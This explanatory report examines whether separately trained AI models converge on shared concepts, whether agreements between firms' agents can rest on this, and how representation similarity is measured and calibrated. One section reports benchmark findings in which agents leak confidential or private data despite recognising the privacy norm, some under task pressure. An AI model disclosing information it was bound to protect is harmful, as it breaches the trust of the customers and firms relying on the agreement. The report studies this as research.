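# Do separately trained AI models learn the same concepts, and can agreements between agents rest on it?

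## What would it take for two AI agents to share a concept?

An AI agent is a trained model, today usually a large language model, with tools that let it act, for example by querying a database, sending a message or approving a payment. Firms have started to let their agents deal with one another, often in ordinary language. An agreement in ordinary language commits two parties to the same thing only if both apply its words to the same cases. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a study of agent communication protocols, argues that besides delivering and formatting messages, a protocol needs a semantic layer so that equivalent concepts mean the same to both agents. A shared vocabulary list helps, but each agent still has to apply it, and the two agents may run on models that different companies trained on different data.

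Separately trained models often encode the same inputs in similar ways. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, two capable agents might mean the same thing by "harm" without anyone having arranged it. How much an agreement between them could rely on this depends on what it means for two agents to share a concept.

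### A clause between two agents

Suppose that firm A and firm B run a delivery service together, that each holds some of the other's data, and that their agents agree to the following clause:

> Neither agent will disclose the other firm's customer records, or any quasi-identifier in them, unless this is necessary to prevent serious harm.

"Customer record" is a common, concrete term. "Quasi-identifier" is a rare term for a field that identifies a person only in combination with others. A postcode usually fits many people, but a postcode, date of birth and sex together may fit just one. "Necessary" is abstract, since applying it means comparing the disclosure with alternatives that nobody took. "Serious harm" is value-laden, meaning that whether it applies depends partly on what people consider good, bad, fair or permissible.

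A concept's extension for an agent is the set of cases to which the agent applies it. A verdict is an agent's decision on whether a case falls under an agreed term. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts (assent, dissent and neutral) and gives an example of two agents whose extensions differ. One agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. The first agent uses the term for cases that raise any concern, but the second uses it only for severe ones. The system then misses cases that the instruction was meant to catch, and neither agent has any sign that they are enforcing different policies.

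### Models, layers and representations

A trained model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a language model mostly consists of repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with the real continuation, and slightly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody writes a definition of "customer" or "harm" into the parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

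The model computes its output in stages, called layers. It splits a text into pieces (words or parts of words) and turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers. In the transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + (\text{what layer } \ell \text{ computes from } h_{\ell-1})$$

A model's representation of an input at layer $\ell$ is the vector $h_\ell$ that encodes the input at that layer. A text has one vector per token at each layer, so researchers need a rule for picking one. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector at the last token. For a thousand texts and a layer 4,096 numbers wide, this gives a table with a thousand rows, one per text, and 4,096 columns.

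What the numbers in a model's vectors encode tends to change with depth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how early layers in an image classifier may respond to edges, and later layers to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene. The seventeenth number in one model's vector has no particular connection to the seventeenth number in another's, and the two vectors may have different lengths. Similarity scores therefore compare relations, roughly whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

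### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's representations to see what information they hold. To test whether a model encodes the difference between proper and improper disclosures, a researcher writes several hundred descriptions of disclosures, labels each one, runs them through the model and collects the representations. The probe multiplies each number in a representation $h$ by a weight in $W$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and uses a function $g$ to turn the sum into a prediction, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the model.

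Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first of sixteen blocks of layers to 31% after the last. A network can't add information about a picture as it processes it, so the later layers must have held the information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion, shown as the raw code of an image file and as a picture. The code contains more information, but a person can't recognize the lion from it quickly enough to run away.

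A good probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the property or uses it. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property, and that later layers may never use the information the probe finds. To test for use, researchers can remove the component of the representation along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was probably relying on that information, but if it doesn't, the model may still hold the same information somewhere else.

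### Same structure, same verdicts, same conduct

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, though Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, consider it fairly uncontroversial that categorisation, inference and decision-making depend on them. According to the classical theory, every complex concept can be analysed into conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for something to fall under it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Classical Theory of Concepts*). If all four terms of the clause could be analysed this way, the firms could settle what the terms mean by writing the conditions into the contract. They might manage this for "customer record" by listing the database tables that count, but a definition of "serious harm" would use other words that also need interpreting.

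On a rival view, concepts are abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. This view suits AI agents better, because an outsider can test an ability without knowing how the agent works inside. Similarly, a model's concept is what it uses to group cases and treat them alike in judgement and action. Interpretability researchers often use the word in a less demanding sense. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not match any category people have named.

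Two agents can have the same concept in at least three senses. They may relate cases to one another in similar ways, give the same verdicts on cases, or act alike on those verdicts. Agents can match in one of these senses but not another more easily than one might expect.

Two agents might rank ten possible disclosures from trivial to disastrous in the same order and with the same distances between neighbours. If agent A counts the top three as preventing "serious harm" when made in time, and agent B counts the top six, they disagree about three of the ten cases. Comparing the order and distances would not reveal this disagreement, because it is about where to draw the line.

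A model's judgments can also differ from its conduct, and there is direct evidence of this for disclosure. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, trained probes on four small open models to separate appropriate from inappropriate flows of information. Although trained only on artificial examples, the probes scored up to 0.84 on an independent benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Only half of the scenarios called for secrecy, so if a leak means a disclosure that the norm forbade, the model failed in most of those cases. Different prompts may account for part of the gap, because the model was asked to judge a disclosure when the probes were applied, but only to respond in character in the role-play.

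The problem also occurs in larger models, and with information that models can state when asked. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) tested agents that handle both images and text, first by asking them about privacy norms and then by letting them act. Qwen3-VL-30B recognised the norms well when asked but still leaked images in over 90% of the cases where sharing violated one. GPT-5 leaked much less than the other models, though still often. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents under pressure to finish a task while keeping confidences, and examined the reasoning behind 38 disclosures by open-weight models (those whose parameters are public). The agents had usually identified the risk correctly in the abstract before they disclosed. The sample contains only agents that disclosed, so it doesn't show how often agents disclose, but it suggests that an agent can judge a risk correctly in general and still breach a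 confidence.

Agents can also coordinate without interpreting their signals the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), simple simulated agents invented signals from scratch. A sender sees the state of its environment and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and picks an action. Both are rewarded only if the receiver picks the one correct action for that state, and the sender never sees which action the receiver picked. The agents always learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some runs the sender would have acted differently on its own signal if it had been the receiver. This caused no problems until new partners joined, when the agents with mismatched interpretations could not coordinate successfully with them. These agents are much simpler than language models, but they show why a record of successful coordination between two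 agents is weak evidence that they interpret a clause the same way.

An agreement needs both agents to reach the same verdicts and act on them. If they don't act on them, the customers' data leaks however good the reasoning was. The agents also need the same verdicts to have a common standard for cases that haven't come up yet, and covering such cases is most of what a clause is for. Schoenegger and colleagues say explicitly that agents do not need identical internal representations, only that their responses to shared, observable events rarely diverge. Similar internal structure matters to the agreement as possible evidence that the agents' verdicts will match.

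### Why obeying one's own reading is not enough

Suppose agent B has a tamper-proof log of every disclosure it made and the verdict that preceded it, and the log shows that B never released anything it classed as forbidden. This doesn't settle whether B kept its agreement with another agent, because the two agents may class different things as forbidden.

Let $F_A$ be the set of disclosures that the clause forbids as agent A reads it, $F_B$ the set that it forbids as agent B reads it, and $D_B$ the disclosures that B makes. The log proves that

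$$D_B \cap F_B = \varnothing .$$

Firm A wanted to know that

$$D_B \cap F_A = \varnothing .$$

The log guarantees this only if every case B may face that belongs to $F_A$ also belongs to $F_B$. Otherwise B can disclose something that belongs to $F_A$ but not to $F_B$, which breaches the clause as A reads it, and B's log will show no breach. The clause binds both agents, so firm B needs the same assurance that every case A may face that belongs to $F_B$ also belongs to $F_A$. Where both agents may face the same kinds of case, $F_A$ and $F_B$ must match on those cases.

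Two agents can disagree in this way even when both act in good faith and read the clause sensibly. Say B sends a market researcher a table of postcodes and order totals, with no names. A quasi-identifier is a field that identifies a person in combination with other fields. Agent B counts only the other fields in the same table, so it considers the postcodes probably harmless. Agent A also counts any data the researcher already holds, which may be enough to pick people out when combined with the postcodes. Both can quote the same definition. Agent A's wider reading forbids more disclosures, whereas a wide reading of "serious harm", in the exception at the end of the clause, forbids fewer. An agent with that reading might hand over records to stop a fraud that would cost one customer a week's wages.

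Agreement on single words may not settle this either. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" and still diverge on "high-risk". There are more ways to diverge on a longer phrase like "necessary to prevent serious harm".

The firms' clause could name an arbiter whose word on "quasi-identifier" is final. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, reports a similar view of how people share concepts, which is that they do so through their social environment rather than through any internal facts, for instance by deferring to experts on what counts as water. An arbiter would help with disputes, but an agent that has to decide within seconds must predict what the arbiter would say, and two agents may predict differently.

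Two agents can agree with each other without agreeing with the people at their firms. Both might count any financial loss as serious harm and always give the same verdicts, even though both firms' lawyers would strongly disagree. Or each agent might match its own firm's staff exactly and disagree with the other agent because the firms themselves disagree. Agreement between models and agreement between a model and people therefore have to be tested separately.

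### From similarity to verdicts

The hope that convergence could support an agreement like this one rests on a chain of four steps:

1. Measured similarity: a score shows that two models' representations are alike on the test inputs, the set of inputs on which a researcher compares them.
2. Shared structure: the models really do place cases in similar relations, and do so beyond the test inputs.
3. Shared concept: each model uses that common structure to group cases and to treat them alike in judgement and action.
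4. Same verdicts on the cases that arise: the groups have the same boundaries where the agreement needs them.

A score may not show shared structure, because the score is faulty or because the test inputs contain plenty of customers but no quasi-identifiers. Shared structure may not amount to a shared concept because, as with probes, a model may encode a distinction without using it. Landau and Keren raise a deeper worry, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light, the correlation alone does not determine whether the state stands for dogs or for dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light. They argue that similarity between models does not settle this question, and that the answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the state. Similarly, a state that occurs for every postcode in the test inputs might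 stand for postcodes or for short codes at the end of an address, and the difference matters when a customer's flat number is in an odd place. Even agents that share a concept can reach different verdicts on borderline cases, as with the ten disclosures.

The chain extends only to the agents' verdicts. The firms would also need a log like agent B's, which connects an agent's verdicts with its conduct. If the chain broke, the agents might still agree, because agents with quite different representations can give the same verdicts. But similar representations would then give the firms no reason to expect agreement, and they would need to find another reason.

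## How is the similarity of two models' representations measured?

To compare two models, researchers run the same $n$ test inputs through both and get two tables of representations, $X$ for model A and $Y$ for model B. Each row of $X$ matches the row of $Y$ for the same input, but the columns have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out.

Suppose model A encodes a text as $(3, 1)$ and model B encodes it as $(1, 3)$. The vectors differ, but B might be a copy of A with the two positions swapped, both in the layer and in the weights that read from it. The two models would then give identical outputs on every text. More generally, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying a layer's vectors $X$ by any invertible matrix $M$ doesn't change the outputs if the next layer's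 weights $W$ are multiplied by $M^{-1}$, since $(XM)(M^{-1}W) = XW$.

Any similarity score has to ignore some differences between representations, and the measures in use vary mainly in which ones. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a score should stay the same when the whole space is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, or when positions are swapped, but should change when one model stretches some directions more than others. Networks that start training from different random parameters tend to stretch similar directions, so the distances between inputs carry information that would be lost in a measure that ignored this stretching.

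### Comparing every pair of inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, people and species. For each model, they compute how dissimilar every two inputs are, for instance as one minus the correlation between their vectors. A thousand texts give 499,500 pairs. RSA is the rank correlation $\rho_S$ between the two lists of dissimilarities:

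$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\text{dissimilarities in } X,\ \text{dissimilarities in } Y\big)$$

RSA compares only the order of the dissimilarities, so doubling a model's largest ones and leaving the rest unchanged would not affect its RSA score with any other model.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses the sizes as well as the order. After subtracting each column's mean,

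$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator looks as if it compares columns, but it also equals a sum over pairs of inputs:

$$\|X^\top Y\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$$

The inner product $x_i\cdot x_j$ is large when model A's vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ are long and point the same way. The sum is large when the pairs with large inner products in one model also have large inner products in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections and overall scale, as Kornblith and colleagues recommended. A variant replaces the inner product with a radial basis function (RBF), which decreases with distance at a rate the researcher sets. If it decreases quickly, only close pairs affect the result.

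### Fitting one representation to the other

Instead of comparing pairs, researchers can move one table onto the other and see how much is left over. The orthogonal Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections, which the matrix $Q$ stands for:

$$d^2_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the tables have different widths, researchers can pad the narrower one with columns of zeros. They usually centre both tables and scale them to the same overall size first, so that the distance also ignores scale. Unlike the other measures, this distance is lower for more similar representations.

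Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more. It finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. With $p$ as the smaller of the two widths, a common summary is the mean of these correlations:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,Yv_i),\qquad \bar\rho=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

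Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same similarity score after any invertible linear change to either representation, including stretching. Two refinements take some account of how much a representation varies in each direction. SVCCA drops the directions with the least variation before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original representation.

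Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same score for essentially any representation if the layer's width is at least the number of test inputs. With a thousand texts and a layer 4,096 numbers wide, for example, plain CCA could not show whether two models are alike.

Model stitching tests the fit by running the result. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe how a researcher takes the first $k$ layers of a model $f$, adds a small trainable layer $h$, and continues with the later layers of a model $g$:

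$$x\to f_1\to\cdots\to f_k\to h\to g_{k+1}\to\cdots\to g_m$$

The layer $h$ can only multiply by a matrix and add a constant. If the combined model still does its task well, the two representations are compatible, apart from differences that $h$ can undo. Stitching ignores linear differences, much as CCA does, and also ignores any information the task doesn't need. But it shows whether $g$'s later layers can use what $f$ encodes, which comparing distances doesn't show directly.

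A trainable map can also make different models look alike. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this in comparisons between models and people. They fitted 20 vision models to millions of human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgments from one fitted model at a time and checked whether that model predicted them better than the others did. Even with millions of artificial judgments, it did so less than 80% of the time, because the linear fitting had removed some of the differences between the models. Stitching two models together involves a similar fit, so a stitched model that performs well is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem.

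### Comparing nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues mainly used a mutual nearest-neighbour score, mKNN. For each input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to it in model A and $N_Y(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

For example, suppose the two delivery firms hold the same six pieces of data, and each model represents each piece by a single number. With $k=2$, the neighbours are:

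| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 0 | email, phone | email, phone | 2 |
| Email | 2 | 2 | name, phone | phone, name | 2 |
| Phone | 6 | 3 | postcode, email | email, name | 1 |
| Postcode | 9 | 7 | phone, email | order total, delivery date | 0 |
| Order total | 20 | 8 | delivery date, postcode | postcode, delivery date | 2 |
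| Delivery date | 24 | 10 | order total, postcode | order total, postcode | 2 |

The models share 9 neighbours out of a possible 12, so mKNN is 0.75. The postcode has no shared neighbours, because its nearest neighbours are contact details in model A and order details in model B.

mKNN ignores everything that leaves the neighbour sets alone, including large changes in distance. If model A moved the order total to 200 and the delivery date to 204, every set in the table would stay the same and so would the score. Linear CKA, which for single numbers is just the squared correlation, would drop from 0.89 to 0.66. CKA can also rise for a poor reason. Leave the six positions as they are in the table and add a seventh input, perhaps a page of computer code, that both models place at 1,000. CKA then exceeds 0.99, although the models disagree about the postcode exactly as before. A few extreme inputs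 can push CKA in either direction.

### Testing the measures on known changes

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed judging similarity measures by their sensitivity and specificity, as medical tests are judged. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation can do, but not to other changes.

To test sensitivity, they took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components (the directions along which the inputs vary) one after another, starting with the one along which they vary least. They recorded how much they had to delete before the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT that differ only in their random starting parameters. CKA crossed this baseline only when 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy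 of a linear probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance crossed its baseline at about 85%, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

PWCCA did badly on specificity. It rated the seventh layers of two differently initialised copies of BERT as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA correctly matched the two seventh layers. In a larger benchmark, Ding and colleagues checked how well each measure tracked differences in probe accuracy and in performance on unfamiliar data. Procrustes distance did consistently well, but on one set of models no measure did statistically better than chance.

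CKA's insensitivity to small components matters when an agreement contains rare terms. CKA is computed from inner products, which depend mostly on the largest components. A distinction that comes up in only a few inputs adds little to the overall variation, so it may well lie in the small components. CKA might then be almost as high if only one model had the distinction as if both did.

BERT is small by today's standards, and later work has extended these tests. *ReSi* (2024) tests similarity measures against two kinds of ground truth. It checks whether a measure tracks differences between the models' predictions, and whether it can tell apart groups of models designed to be similar within a group and different between groups. More recent research has concentrated on the problem that unrelated representations can get high scores.

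### How width and depth raise a score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models get higher scores without being more alike. One comes from the width of the representations. Fill two tables with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Any column of $X$ will correlate slightly with any column of $Y$ by accident, and the square of their covariance is $1/(n-1)$ on average. CKA's numerator adds up these squares over all pairs of columns. With widths $d_X$ and $d_Y$, the total is

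$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\Big\|_F^2=\frac{d_X d_Y}{n-1}$$

which doesn't vanish when the tables are wide. After dividing by the denominator, the chance score of CKA grows roughly as width over number of inputs, $d/n$, until it levels off towards 1.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over random pairings of the inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}}{n-1}$$

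Here $r$ is a representation's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which it varies. For two random tables with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, the chance score is about 0.80. Trained models usually concentrate their variation in far fewer directions than they have columns. If the effective dimension of both tables were 50, the chance score would be only 0.05. Width is therefore a rough guide to the chance score, which can differ between two layers of the same width.

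Width also inflates CKA when two representations are related. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations with a true CKA of any chosen value, such as 0.25, and prove that the measured score tends to 1 as the width grows while the number of inputs stays fixed. When they pass the same inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, CKA still rises with width.

For mKNN, the chance score doesn't depend on width. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in model A is among its $k$ neighbours in model B with probability $k/(n-1)$, so the expected score is

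$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mKNN}_k]=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

The chance score is 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs. It is 2/5 in the six-input example, so the score of 0.75 there is less impressive than it looks. RSA's chance score also stayed near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, regardless of width.

The other distortion comes from depth. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs. Even if every score were pure chance, some would be higher than others, and the maximum over many pairs tends to be higher than the maximum over few. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

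$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures how much chance scores vary, and $C$ is a constant. The growth is slow, since going from 2 layers per model to 128 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of only about 2.6. But deeper models are usually wider too, so the two distortions add up, and both favour large models. A study of whether models grow more alike as they grow more capable can hardly ignore this.

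### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both distortions by measuring the chance score directly. For one pair of layers, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the observed score $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$ on the correctly paired tables.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that model A's vector for one text is next to model B's vector for another, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
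3. Sort all the scores, including the observed one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale, so that a score at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Shuffling preserves each model's geometry, including its width and effective dimension, and breaks only the pairing between the two models' representations. With a threshold of 0.81, the correction reduces a CKA of 0.85 to $0.04/0.19$, or about 0.21. With a threshold of 0.012, it barely changes an mKNN of 0.60, which becomes about 0.595.

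If a study reports the best of many layer pairs, it has to repeat the whole search for each shuffle. The researcher reorders model B's representations of the inputs, using the same order in every layer, then recomputes the similarity of every layer pair and records the maximum. The threshold is based on these maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still leaves the reported similarity somewhat inflated.

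The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the test inputs contained ten texts about each of a hundred customers, two models might score above the threshold just because both can tell the customers apart. The researcher would then have to restrict the shuffles to preserve this grouping, for example by shuffling only among texts about the same customer. A calibrated score above zero means only that the models are more alike than a random pairing would make them.

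In the evidence for convergence, calibration removed most of the upward trend in CKA but left the trend in mKNN almost unchanged. Shi and colleagues object that the correction for depth can produce such a result by itself. The threshold for a maximum usually depends on the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest observed score. Suppose two small models reach a maximum of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10, and two larger ones reach 0.55 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.36, so the larger models now score lower, even though their best layers may have had a low chance score. Shi and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in one family of language models. mKNN is much less affected because all layer pairs have the same chance score. For CKA, researchers can use a debiased version whose chance score is zero at every layer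 pair, or they can choose the layers before looking at the scores, though the chance score may still differ between models.

### How the test inputs affect the score

All these scores describe two models on a particular set of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) checked how many photographs a stable score needs, using a collection with 1,000 classes. Linear CKA stabilised at ten photographs per class, or 10,000 in total. RBF CKA with a fast fall-off needed 30,000, because measures that emphasise close pairs depend more on the fine details of the particular photographs. The paper also concluded that the models' training objective drives how consistent their similarities are across datasets.

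The number of inputs also affects mKNN. As inputs are added, each input's ten nearest neighbours move closer to it, so the score depends on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues compared vision models with language models on photographs and their captions, using $k=10$. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 pairs, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The score expected by chance fell faster, so the median rose from about 2.3 to about 14 times chance. For copies of one language model trained from different random starting points, the score hardly changed. Scores from sets of different sizes were comparable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs, at least for $k=10$ and $k=100$.

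For the two firms, what the inputs are about matters more than how many there are. Suppose they test their agents' models on 1,000 texts, of which 990 are about everyday matters and 10 are about quasi-identifiers. The models have a neighbour overlap of 0.60 on the everyday texts and none at all on the other ten. Their mKNN is

$$\frac{990\times 0.60+10\times 0}{1000}=0.594$$

If the two models had agreed on quasi-identifiers as well as on everything else, their score would have been 0.600 instead of 0.594, a difference too small to notice. Null calibration doesn't make it more visible, since with a threshold of 0.012 the two scores become 0.595 and 0.589. Measures that compare all pairs of texts have the same weakness, because only about 2% of the pairs include any of the ten texts about quasi-identifiers. If half of the 1,000 texts were about quasi-identifiers, the same two models would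 score 0.30.

The firms could avoid this by reporting the overlap for the quasi-identifier texts separately, but they would need more than ten such texts or a smaller $k$. With $k=10$, each text has only nine others of its kind, so at least one of its ten neighbours must be about something else, even in a model that groups them perfectly. Published scores are unlikely to help. Huh and colleagues, and later Gröger and colleagues, compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia images and captions, and few of those captions are likely to be about which fields in a customer database identify a person.

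## Are models' representations converging?

Representational convergence is the claim that different models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable. Models can be alike without converging in this sense. Two firms with an agreement to keep need their agents' models to be alike now, on the cases the agreement covers. Convergence matters to them mainly as evidence of whether better models would close the remaining gap. Most of the evidence on convergence comes from comparing language models with vision models. Only a few studies compare language models with one another, although that comparison is the most relevant to agents.

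### The Platonic hypothesis and its evidence

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models trained on photographs and models trained on text both come to represent the statistics of the events in the world that produced their data. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, photographs and texts are the shadows. Huh and colleagues expected models' representations to become more similar as models get larger and train on more data and more varied tasks.

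Part of their evidence comes from vision models alone. They tested 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks and grouped them by how many tasks they solved. A task counted as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score. They then compared the models within each group using mKNN with ten neighbours on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another more than models that solved few. However, 49 of the 78 were instances of one small network, ResNet-18, trained on different collections of images, some of them synthetic. The weak models may have differed partly because they were trained on such different images.

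The better-known comparison is between language and vision models. A model trained only on text and one trained only on images share no training files, so shared files can't explain any similarity between them. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. They then checked whether the images closest to a given image in the vision model had the captions closest to its caption in the language model. Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models more closely. The match was closest with CLIP, a family of vision models trained on images together with text, and weakened when CLIP models were trained further on image classification.

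The highest score in this comparison was only 0.16, which means that the two models shared an average of about 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours. This is about sixteen times the chance score of roughly 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or reflects major differences between the models.

Some of the gap probably comes from the captions, which leave out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions gave higher scores on another set of images. They also concede that their mathematical argument strictly holds only if image and text carry the same information, and that a picture can't convey an idea such as a belief in freedom of speech.

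The choice of measure in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" affects what its evidence can support. The paper first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same kind. It then used nearest neighbours, on the grounds that it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable for concepts. But the hypothesis is about a shared model of reality as a whole, and the nearest-neighbour measure only compares which few inputs each model places closest together.

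### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 captioned images, using all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' capability, before and after null calibration, which corrects a score for the similarity that shuffled inputs would produce. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for mKNN.

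They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. To check whether models also converge on how close those inputs are, they used a version of CKA that responds only to close pairs, and found no similarity after calibration. In a test with video models, mKNN again rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video model sizes.

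The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, but not the other way round. Gröger and colleagues therefore describe their result as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

The difference could matter to the two delivery firms. Suppose their agents decide whether a disclosure causes "serious harm" by finding the most similar precedent and giving the same verdict. Aristotelian convergence would help here, because agents that agree on which precedent is nearest will agree on the verdict. It would not help much if each agent instead applied the term to everything within a certain distance of a clear case. Agents with the same neighbours could still disagree, because one might place a borderline case twice as far away as the other does.

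### Could calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues doubt that calibration has disposed of global convergence, because calibrating the best score over all pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. They measured the trend in four families of language models, as the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models:

| Language models | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
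|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Only Pythia kept its trend, and only Pythia's raw score grew faster than the chance score. When Shi and colleagues compared the models at a fixed layer instead, either the middle or the last, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

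Calling the question "open" seems right, but their results don't restore the original claim either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the best score, but the trend reversed.

More worryingly, the trends can depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues clip the largest values in each representation before comparing models. Without clipping, BLOOMZ's middle-layer trends reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. This is one model family at one depth, but it affects the neighbour trend (mKNN), which had survived calibration.

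Shi and colleagues explain the disagreement between studies by ordering the tests of similarity from strong to weak, in what mathematicians call a lattice. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. The main chain runs as follows:

1. The models agree on all distances between inputs.
2. They agree on all distances up to a common scale.
3. They agree on the order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the farthest.
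4. For each input, they agree on the ranking of the other inputs from nearest to farthest.
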